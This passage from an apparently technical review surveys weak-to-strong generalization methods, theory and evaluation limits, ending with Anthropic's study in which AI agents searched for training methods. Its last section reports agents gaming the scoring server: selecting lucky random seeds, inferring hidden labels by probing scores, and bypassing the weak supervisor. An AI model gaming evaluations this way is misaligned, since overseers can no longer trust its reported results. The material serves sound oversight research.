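| Wild animals | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
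| Tissue samples | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite photographs | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

The average performance gap recovered (PGR) with plain training was 1.8%, compared with about 61% on ordinary photographs. On the satellite images, the student again scored below its supervisor, though by only half a point. Training with the confidence loss lowered the student's score further, to 24.8.

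RAVEN starts from the observation that supervisors with similar training differ much more from one another on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so it pays to find the best one. It has two stages:

1. The student trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree, and each supervisor counts equally.
2. Training continues on all the examples. After each adjustment to the student, the method also adjusts the supervisors' weights, giving more weight to those whose labels fit the student's predictions.

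The student usually ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, though it never saw a correct label. Jeon and colleagues explain this by assuming that the best supervisor tends to agree with the group's combined answer. The assumption is reasonable when supervisors make different mistakes, but if most of them shared a mistake, the procedure would favour the ones that made it. The supervisors in the experiment mostly differed only in the random numbers used to start training, and Jeon and colleagues question whether that captures the variety among human experts.

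RAVEN raised the average PGR on the three collections to 16%, leaving most of the gap. It did better on text, where the problem was milder. In Jeon and colleagues' text experiments, students given plain training always outperformed their supervisors, by 0.3 to more than 10 percentage points. In one experiment, a supervisor that had learned people's preferences about helpfulness judged harmlessness instead. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on its judgments recovered 22% of the gap with plain training and 59% with RAVEN, as judged by GPT-4o.

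### Using only some of the weak labels

If bad labels can leave a student worse off, ignoring some of them might be better. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the student to estimate the probability that it already knows the answer. A 14-billion-parameter model's estimate was 99.6% for the question about cells that divide without control, whose answer is "cancer", and 13.4% for "acid snow".

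When the estimate is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. This method uses the student's answer only where it is likely to be right, whereas the confidence loss uses it for every example.

Lang and colleagues tested it with the real GPT-2 as supervisor and Qwen-14B as student. The table gives accuracy in percent.

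| Dataset | Supervisor | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective labels | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |

On BoolQ, the student trained with the confidence loss did worse than its supervisor, with a PGR of about −11%. Selective labels gave the best results on all three datasets, but their PGR on BoolQ was only 15%. That rose to 41% with a stronger supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, though one of the competing losses did about equally well with that supervisor.

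In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) assessed the supervisor's labels instead of the student's knowledge. They trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each label was correct, and kept the labels with the highest scores. Burns and colleagues had earlier kept only the labels about which the supervisor was most confident, but this helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy.

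On general-knowledge questions, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model that scored 43.1% supervised a 13-billion-parameter one that scored 73.8% before training. The student scored 74.7% after plain training on the supervisor's labels, 80.9% after training on filtered labels, and 81.2% after training on correct labels. The measured recovery depends heavily on the starting point. By PGR, which measures progress from the supervisor's score, plain training recovered 83% of the gap, but the untrained student would already have scored 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the untrained student's score instead, and on that scale plain training recovered 12% and filtering 96%.

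Filtering also made bootstrapping more effective in chess. In a chain of Qwen3 models running from 600 million to 14 billion parameters, the final model solved 48.2% of puzzles with filtering, compared with 39.1% without it and 40.0% with training on correct moves. Filtering can beat training on correct moves because it selects different puzzles, most of them easier. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept one filtered selection of puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official ones, the student's score hardly changed. Filtering did less well with OLMo2 models, where the largest student solved 41.5% of puzzles with filtering and 54.5% with correct moves.

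Both ways of selecting labels need correct answers to some other set of questions, to train either the student's estimate of its own knowledge or the filter. Lang and colleagues found that their estimates carried over from science questions to reading, common sense and mathematics. The filter carried over from one mathematics benchmark to a harder one, but did poorly when the form of the task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Neither study could test whether its method carries over from questions people can answer to questions they can't. EleutherAI argues that even if a student generalises as desired, someone has to verify that it has, and that doing so requires a more reliable source of correct answers than ordinary human supervision.

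## Why a student can exceed its teacher, and when it cannot

Burns and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 outdid its weak supervisors because their labels brought out knowledge it already had. Later mathematical work explains how large such gains should be, at least for simple models. In those models, a student improves on its supervisor (these papers often say "teacher") by failing to learn some of the supervisor's errors, so whether it can improve depends on what stops it from learning them.

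### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied regression, in which a model predicts a number for each example. They measure how far apart two sets of predictions are by their average squared difference, $d(f,g)=\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]$. If $t$ is the truth, $w$ the supervisor's labels and $s$ what the student predicts after training on them, then

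$$d(s,t)\le d(w,t)-d(s,w)$$

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. Since the misfit can't be negative, the student is never worse than its supervisor, and it is better whenever some misfit remains. The result rests on four assumptions:

- Squared error is both what training minimises and how the final predictions are judged.
- The functions the student can learn form a *convex* set, meaning that if it can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. This holds when training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network.
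- The student finds the function in this set that is closest to the weak labels over the whole distribution of examples, not just over a sample.
- The truth is in the set, so the student could learn the task perfectly from correct labels.

The supervisor's labels can come from any function at all.

Suppose three examples have true values (1, 2, 0). The student can learn any three values as long as the last is 0. The table compares two supervisors using the sum of squared differences instead of the average.

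| | Weak labels | Student learns | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 0) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Supervisor B | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Supervisor A is off by 1 on the first example and by 2 on the third, for a total squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. The student can't reproduce the error on the third example, so it removes 4 of the 5. Supervisor B's only error is on the first example, where the student can express any value, so the student copies it in full. Supervisor B is more accurate than A but produces a much worse student, because the student removes only the errors it cannot represent.

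The proof is geometric. Picture the student's convex set as a region and the weak labels as a point outside it. Training takes the student to the nearest point of the region, called the *projection* of the labels. The squared distance from the labels to the truth splits into three terms:

$$\|w-t\|^2=\|w-s\|^2+\|s-t\|^2+2\langle w-s,\,s-t\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If the last term is zero or positive, the inequality follows. To check this, move from $s$ a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way toward $t$. Both points are in the convex set, so the new point is too, and it can't be closer to the labels than $s$ is:

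$$\|w-s-\varepsilon(t-s)\|^2\ge\|w-s\|^2$$

Expanding the left side, cancelling and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives $2\langle w-s,\,s-t\rangle+\varepsilon\|t-s\|^2\ge 0$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the second term vanishes, so the first can't be negative.

If the region is flat and has no edges, as in the example, the lines from $s$ to the labels and from $s$ to the truth meet at a right angle. The last term is then zero, and the result is an equality, Pythagoras's theorem. An edge can bring the student's error below the bound. If the student also can't express a first value above 1.5, supervisor A's labels lead it to (1.5, 2, 0). The misfit is then 4.25 and the bound is 0.75, but the student's error is 0.25.

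### When the assumptions fail

A student can disagree with its supervisor without being more accurate. An untrained student, which still predicts (0, 0, 0), has a misfit of 12 with supervisor A's labels, but its error is 5, the same as the supervisor's. Misfit guarantees an improvement only if it remains after the student has fitted the labels as closely as it can.

It matters more in practice that the truth may lie outside the student's reach. If the true values are (1, 2, 1) and the supervisor gets all of them right, the same student learns (1, 2, 0) and does worse than its supervisor. It has discarded correct information in the way it previously discarded an error. For a student whose set is flat, Li and Cai give the exact gain:

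$$\text{gain}=\|\text{supervisor's error outside the student's reach}\|^2-\|\text{truth outside the student's reach}\|^2$$

This is 4 − 0 = 4 with supervisor A and the original truth, and 0 − 1 = −1 with the perfect supervisor and the new truth.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for a student that can only approximate the truth and is trained on a limited number of labels. This version has extra error terms, which shrink as the student's representation improves and the number of labels grows.

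In simulations with small networks by Charikar and colleagues, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. They also used real data on molecular properties, with a large pretrained chemistry model as the student and eight much smaller models as supervisors. On one dataset, the students' predicted errors (the supervisor's error minus the misfit) ranged from 0.90 to 1.20, and their actual errors from 1.07 to 1.24. Every student's error was above the limit set by the simple inequality, by 0.04 to 0.17, so the assumptions held only approximately. The student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error, and Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing among students by predicted error. But calculating it requires the supervisor's true error, and a developer with enough correct labels to measure that could test the students directly.

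Another of their simulations shows that a bigger model isn't always the stronger one. With little pretraining data, an eight-layer network learned a worse representation than a two-layer one. When the larger network then trained on the smaller one's labels, its accuracy fell by about the amount of the misfit.

The original theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no questions like those Burns and colleagues used. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to a wider family of losses that includes the cross-entropy used in those experiments. For cross-entropy, misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

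### Correcting labels from similar examples

A student can also correct a teacher's mistake that it is able to copy, if copying it would mean getting similar examples wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with film reviews. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label if the counts are equal.

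A student that only weighs individual words could match this rule perfectly by looking at those two words, and would learn nothing more. The student in the experiment was a simple classifier that used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. For example, the rule would wrongly label a review positive if it called a film "an incredible waste of two hours", but would correctly label "a horrible waste of two hours" negative. The two reviews have almost the same embedding. If the student labelled the first one positive, it would probably mislabel many similar reviews that the rule labels correctly, so it fits the labels best overall by labelling the first review negative.

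This works under two conditions. The student has to give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours, and the wrongly labelled examples need enough correctly labelled neighbours. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan measure the strength of these connections with a number $c$. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer and doesn't disagree with the labels too often, a simplified form of their bound is

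$$\text{error}\le\text{disagreement with the weak labels}+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of wrong labels. If $c$ is 0, the bound is never lower than $\alpha$, so it doesn't show any correction. A larger $c$ can bring it below $\alpha$, which means that the student must be better than its labels.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from the rule | 11% | 33% |
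| Measured $c$ | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the labels | 12% | 29% |
| Student's error on reviews the rule labelled | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on reviews without a label | 16% | 29% |

The student's figures are the worst of five runs. For negative reviews, the formula gives a bound of 9%, and the student corrected most of the wrong labels. For positive reviews, the bound is 37%, which does not guarantee any correction, and none occurred. The measured values of $c$ are estimates, based on paraphrases written by language models and a search that could miss the worst case.

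The last row shows a separate benefit. The student never trained on the reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, but it still did much better on them than guessing, which would be wrong half the time, because they resembled the labelled reviews. A supervisor that can judge only some examples may therefore still be useful on the rest, if they resemble the ones it can judge. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, training on easy chess puzzles didn't help with hard ones, possibly because the two weren't similar enough.

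*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a related way for a student neural network to exceed its teacher. In a picture of a dog, the face may be an easy clue and the tail a harder one. A weak model that recognises only faces still correctly labels pictures that show both. A stronger student can learn from these pictures what tails look like, and then recognise dogs in pictures that show only the tail, where the weak model could only guess. This requires many examples that contain both clues.

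### Too few labels and too many

Training on more weak labels does not always make a better student. Oh and colleagues paired images of handwritten digits so that both were odd or both were even, and dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness to make them hard clues. The models had to classify each pair as odd or even.

| Number of weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
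|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The student did worse than its supervisor with 500 labels, beat it by about 2 points with 1,000 or 1,500, and lost most of that advantage with more. These are averages of five runs whose results varied by 1 to 4 points, so the decline could be due to chance. A decline was clearer in a simulation with 20,000 labels from a supervisor that was 85% accurate. The student was nearly perfect early in training, when it still contradicted the wrong labels, but its accuracy fell as it learned to fit them. The language-model students in Burns and colleagues' experiments often peaked partway through training, and may have declined for the same reason.

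*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) isolates the effect of the number of labels by giving the student no other advantage over its supervisor. Both are linear models with $p$ coefficients. The supervisor learns from noisy data, then labels $m$ new examples. The student chooses the smallest coefficients that reproduce every label exactly.

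If $m$ is at least $p$, the labels determine all the coefficients, and the student copies its supervisor exactly. With fewer labels, the student can keep only part of what the supervisor learned. It loses some correct knowledge and some errors, and it does better than the supervisor if it loses more of the errors than of the knowledge. This requires some directions in the data to vary more than others. The student tends to keep more of what the supervisor learned about the directions that vary most, and these may hold more of the signal. If all directions vary equally, the student loses knowledge and errors in the same proportion and gains nothing.

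The lower limit on $m$ depends on how the variance is spread across directions. Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the variance along the $i$-th direction is $i^{-a}$, so a larger $a$ means that a few directions dominate, and they let $p$ grow very large while $m$ remains a fixed share of it. For $a$ between 1 and 2, any share below 100% makes the student better than its supervisor. For $a$ between 2 and about 2.4, the share must exceed a threshold that depends on the noise. In some noisy cases, a small number of labels helps, a larger number doesn't, and a still larger number helps again.

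In Charikar and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, extra labels only bring the student closer to its guaranteed gain. Their student gains because it cannot reproduce some of the teacher's errors, however many labels it sees, whereas Zeinalpour and Najafi's student could reproduce all of them with enough labels. Large language models can fit a wide range of patterns, so they may be closer to the second case. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found that past a certain point, more labels from a weaker language model led the student to overfit to it and lose its advantage.

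### Errors that both models share

A student has little reason to reject a mistake that it would have made anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether supervisors and students with similar mistakes make worse pairs. To compare models fairly, they had to allow for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. Their measure of similarity builds on this one:

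$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues trained three students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, using 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues and the confidence loss. The more similar a student and its supervisor were before this training, the less the student improved on its starting accuracy, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects the gap in accuracy between the two models. After correction for that gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still unlikely to be due to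 chance.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or correctly trained student is right | 89.2% |

The "weak" supervisors were more accurate than the students at first, because they had already trained on each task. They also knew things that the students didn't. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues take this as proof that knowledge passed from supervisor to student. Some of that 42.2% could be luck, since two training runs of the same model don't make identical mistakes. Even so, the last row of the table suggests that a student that combined both models' knowledge could exceed the strong ceiling.

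The trend among language models is unfavourable, because more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by comparing 130 models in groups of similar accuracy, counting only pairs from different developers. They also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B, judging without an answer key, accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). These findings are all correlations, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

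### Choosing a supervisor

A supervisor's accuracy can be a poor guide to its value because the student filters out some errors and not others. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student has an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. In their simulation, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34 when supervisors' errors followed a structure, compared with 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions. Li and Cai leave open how common such structure is in practice.

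The problem also affects methods that combine several supervisors. The usual method gives the most weight to the supervisors with the smallest errors, so it may almost ignore one that makes large errors the student cannot reproduce. That supervisor should get the most weight, because the student would discard its errors.

Li and Cai prove that, without correct labels, a developer cannot in general identify the best supervisor from the supervisors' labels and what the student learns from them. In a three-value version of their example, the student again always predicts 0 for the last value. The supervisor's labels are (2, 1, 1), so the student learns (2, 1, 0), and the misfit is 1.

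| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 1) | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| (−0.5, 0, −1) | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student is worse than its supervisor in one case and better in the other. The developer needs correct labels to tell the two cases apart, but a small set is enough. In Li and Cai's setting, with squared error and linear students, the number of labels needed depends on how many supervisors are being compared, not on how complicated the student's representation is.

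### A limit on evaluation with a weak judge

Whether a student has exceeded its supervisor is also hard to measure without correct labels. Using a weaker model's answers as the answer key can reverse a ranking. Suppose the weaker model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model X is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and model Y is right on the same 80 and 15 more. X agrees with the weaker model on 95 questions and Y on only 85, so Y scores lower even though it answers more questions correctly.

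A common remedy is to buy some correct labels and use them to estimate the judge's bias. If the judge passes 80% of a model's answers in a large sample, and a small sample with expert labels shows that it is 5 points too generous, the corrected estimate is 75%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many expert labels a judge can save in this way. The answer depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones:

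$$\text{value of each expert label}\le\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

A value of 2 means that 100 expert labels with the judge's help are as informative as 200 without it. Let $b$ be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and $A$ the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that if $0.5\le A\le b$, then $\rho^2\le 0.5$. The judge can then reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives.

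The reason is that a judge with $A\le b$ makes at least as many mistakes as the model it evaluates. If the model fails on 5% of questions and the judge is wrong on 5% of its verdicts, the judge gives as many wrong verdicts as there are failures to find.

The limit holds when every true verdict is pass or fail, the questions are a random sample, and the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for the standard correction method. $A$ measures how well the judge recognises correct answers, which equals its own accuracy at the task only when each question has two possible answers. With more options, a judge can be wrong about the answer and still be right to reject the model's. If judging is much easier than doing the task, $A$ can exceed $b$, and the limit no longer applies. For example, a judge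 that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, the value of an expert label was nearly always below 2, and often well below. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the only exceptions occurred when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

This result applies fairly directly to rubrics when the grader passes or fails an answer on a single criterion and an expert could do the same. Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time, both on answers that meet the criterion and on answers that don't. If a policy meets the criterion 40% of the time, the formula implies that each expert verdict combined with the grader's verdicts is worth up to 2.7 expert verdicts alone. If training raises the policy's rate to 95%, that maximum falls to 1.3. A grader can therefore save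 a lot of expert work early in training but little by the end, even if it hasn't become less accurate.

### Fitting labels and maximising a score

The theorems about students do not cover a policy trained on rubric scores. They describe a student trained to match a target, so if a label is 2, predicting 3 is as bad as predicting 1. Training on rubric scores instead favors any change that raises the score.

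Disagreement with the supervisor therefore has a different effect in rubric training. The student of supervisor A did well because it failed to reproduce some of the labels. In rubric training, an answer that doesn't get an undeserved point receives a lower reward than one that does, so training makes the first answer less likely. A policy can still be better than its rubric writer, but for other reasons, for example because checking an answer is easier than writing one.

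Even random grading errors matter more when the aim is to get a high score than when it is to predict scores. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus a grading error, and the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. A student that learns to predict scores from many examples will average out most of the error. But if a policy writes sixteen answers and the highest-scoring one is selected, that answer scores about 2.5 above average, with half of this coming from quality and half from error in its favour.

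The theorems come closer to applying when a developer trains a grader or reward model on a weaker model's verdicts, because the grader is then being fitted to labels. It might well become more accurate than the weaker model. Shared errors could also matter for rubrics, although Goel and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions. In the garlic example, if the rubric writer and the policy both lacked information about botulism, the warning would be missing from both the rubric and the answer.

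A grader that exceeds its supervisor may still be unsafe to train against. The misfit inequality limits the grader's average error over the examples it learned from, but training a policy against the grader changes which answers are common. Suppose the grader correctly gives 99% of a policy's answers a score of 0.5, but gives a perfect 1.0 to the remaining 1%, which are worthless. Under the idealised reinforcement learning formula used earlier, with a penalty strength of 0.1, those worthless answers would make up 60% of the trained policy's answers.

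## AI agents set to improve weak-to-strong training

Theory can explain why a student outperforms its supervisor, but developers still have to find a training method that works with their own models and data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents search for such a method. The agents' best method recovered 97% of the performance gap between two small models, while two of the researchers had recovered 23% on the same task. But a score based on correct labels guided the agents throughout, and people supervising a more capable model would not have that score.

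### Nine agents and a scoring server

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with 500 million parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people had preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues got their worst results. The training examples came from two collections of human preferences, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test examples came from the same collections and from two benchmarks not used in training, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

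The researchers' 23% was the best result from seven days of tuning four known methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about, using the student's judgments without training it, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days. Each had its own workspace, the code for the known methods and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training examples. The agents shared their findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

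| Method | PGR on chat preferences |
|---|---|
| The agents' best method | 0.97 |
| Find a consistent direction in the student's internal activity and weight examples by it | 0.93 |
| Estimate when the weak labels are wrong and correct them | 0.78 |
| Keep the half of the labels that best fit the student's internal picture of the data | 0.75 |
| Train on the supervisor's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
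| Soften the labels that the student finds hardest to learn | 0.62 |
| Best known method, tuned by the researchers | 0.23 |

Wen and colleagues explain five of the agents' methods in detail, but not the one that reached 0.97.

The comparison was uneven because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also benefited from starting directions that people set for them. Without those directions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas, and their best result was a little under three times the researchers' 0.23.

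### Correcting the supervisor with the student's own opinion

The method that reached 0.78 treats the true answers as unknown and the weak labels as clues to them. It has five steps:

1. Before any training, the student compares each pair of answers several times, with different wordings of the question and with the answers in both orders. The program records how strongly it favours one answer each time.
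2. For each pair, the program notes the supervisor's confidence, the student's average opinion, how much that opinion varied, and whether the two models agree.
3. From these four measurements, it estimates how often the supervisor is wrong about pairs of that kind.
4. It combines the weak label with the student's opinion to get a corrected label, which is a probability.
5. The student trains on the corrected labels. The program then repeats the estimates using the trained student's opinions, corrects the labels again and trains again.

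The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being the better one, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right about 70% of such pairs, whichever answer is better, the chance that A is better is

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7}\approx 0.63$$

The student therefore trains on a label that favours A, although the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor were right about 95% of such pairs, A's probability would fall to 17% and the label would favour B.

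It may seem odd that the program can estimate the supervisor's error rate without correct labels. It does so by looking for the rate that best explains the weak labels, given what the student believes. Say the student gives A a 90% chance on average over some group of pairs, and the supervisor chooses A for only 60% of them. If the supervisor is right with probability $r$, then

$$0.9\,r+0.1\,(1-r)=0.6$$

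and $r$ is 0.625. The actual method allows different error rates for the two answers and lets them vary from pair to pair, but the reasoning is the same.

This calculation assumes the student's predictions are accurate. If the student is confidently wrong about those pairs, the program will treat the supervisor's correct labels as errors and replace them with wrong ones.

### Finding a consistent direction

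The method that reached 0.93 looks inside the student. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and some weighted sum of those numbers may reflect whether the model "thinks" a statement is true. Researchers call such a weighted sum a *direction*. The method works as follows:

1. The student reads every pair of answers in both orders, and the program records the numbers from each layer.
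2. The program searches for a direction that clearly favours one answer in each pair and still favours the same answer when the order changes. This search, known as CCS, uses no labels.
3. The direction divides the answers into two groups but gives no sign of which group is better. The program chooses the interpretation that agrees with the supervisor on most pairs.
4. Each pair gets a weight. Where the direction and the supervisor agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences, and where they disagree, it is close to zero. The student then trains on the weak labels, seeing high-weight pairs more often.
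5. The program makes small random changes to the trained student and moves toward those that make its predictions more confident and more consistent between the two orders. This stage uses no labels either.

In the last step, suppose the student gives A a 90% chance when A comes first, and gives B a 20% chance when B comes first. The second figure implies an 80% chance for A. The two estimates for A differ by 0.1, so the consistency is 0.9. A student that gives 90% to whichever answer comes first has a consistency of 0.2.

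The agents ran the whole procedure sixteen times with different random seeds and averaged the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

### What the weak labels contribute

The supervisor only has to determine which of the two interpretations of the direction is right. Suppose the direction is right about 85% of pairs and the supervisor about 65%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 60.5% of pairs, and a thousand pairs are enough to identify the right interpretation with near certainty. A supervisor that was right only 55% of the time could do the same with a few thousand pairs.

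Both methods therefore take much of their information from the student and use the weak labels mainly to establish what the student should judge. A student can plausibly supply this much information. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained models without outside labels and got results competitive with training on human labels, on tasks covering common misconceptions, school mathematics and the helpfulness of chat answers.

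The supervisor still needs to establish the question, because a student's judgments may be strong and consistent but based on something else, such as which answer is longer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and similar methods on data with a distracting feature that stood out more than the intended one. When the prompt clearly asked whether political statements were true, most of the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

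Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods, which can use weak labels to counter this. In the agents' method, however, the labels can only decide which way to read the direction the program has found. If that direction tracks length, the labels can't replace it with one that tracks quality, although later training on the weak labels may reduce the damage.

The other results in the table make it harder to judge how much the student's own knowledge contributed. One of the four known methods used the student's untrained judgments, and none of the four scored above 0.23, so simply using those judgments evidently doesn't bring out what the student knows. The method that starts with the supervisor's most confident labels reached 0.68 without using the student's judgments. It resembles one of the methods the researchers had tuned, which trains on confident labels alone. The large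 difference between two such similar methods suggests that details of the tuning, or the selection of lucky runs, account for part of the agents' gains.

### Mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions and computer programs were correct. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but could not add or remove parts of the method. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics. On code it reached 0.47, which Anthropic describes as still double the result of the human-tuned methods. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

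Wen and colleagues explain that the failed method relies heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. One would expect this failure if the student supplies most of the information.

The researchers also tested the label-correcting method on a much larger model. They used Anthropic's production data and training systems to train Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which chat answers were more helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The technical account identifies the tested method as the one that had reached 0.78, so the result doesn't show that the 0.97 method fails on a large model. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the tested method as the agents' most effective one.

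According to Wen and colleagues, the untrained student's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. For example, if the student gives each answer a 50% chance and the supervisor is right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the supervisor's choice a 70% chance. The corrected label then always favours the same answer as the original, so the student learns little more than it would from plain training.

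The researchers suspect that they asked for the preferences badly, because they had the model reply with only a single letter, A or B. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger opinions. They also conclude more generally that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets, and work elsewhere only if those features are present.

### How correct labels guided the search

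Wen and colleagues removed all correct labels from the agents' workspaces, but the server used correct labels to calculate each PGR, and the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. The researchers write that "essentially our test set is a validation set". A *validation set* is data used to choose between methods. The winner's score on it is usually too high, because picking the highest score selects for luck as well as merit. If a hundred methods all had a true PGR of 0.60, and chance moved each measured result by about 0.05, the best would score about 0.73.

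Some agents deliberately exploited chance. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

Agents also worked out correct labels from the scores. If an agent changes only one prediction and the PGR rises, the new prediction is right. They did this for the five test examples their models were least certain about. With 1,000 examples and a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, correcting five predictions would raise PGR by at most 0.025, so this trick alone could not explain a score of 0.97. A submission limit stopped such tricks only when it was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and kept using the tricks.

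On the other two tasks, the agents found ways to avoid using the supervisor at all:

- In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct.
- In coding, they grouped programs by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.
- Also in coding, they wrote tests for the programs and ran them.

The researchers had not predicted these tricks. They had chosen chat preferences for the main search because that task was harder to cheat on, and Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries. Testing on less familiar examples wouldn't have been enough to expose the cheating, since methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder questions set aside for that test.

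The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics, which is good evidence that its success wasn't just luck with the chat examples. Its 0.97 on chat is less informative because the agents had spent days improving that score.

Later experiments have used similar setups without repeating this one directly. Wen and colleagues had advised future researchers to use several datasets during the search and then test on an entirely new one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used this kind of check, testing the best method its agents found on a benchmark they had not used. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. Their best methods could outperform ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one.

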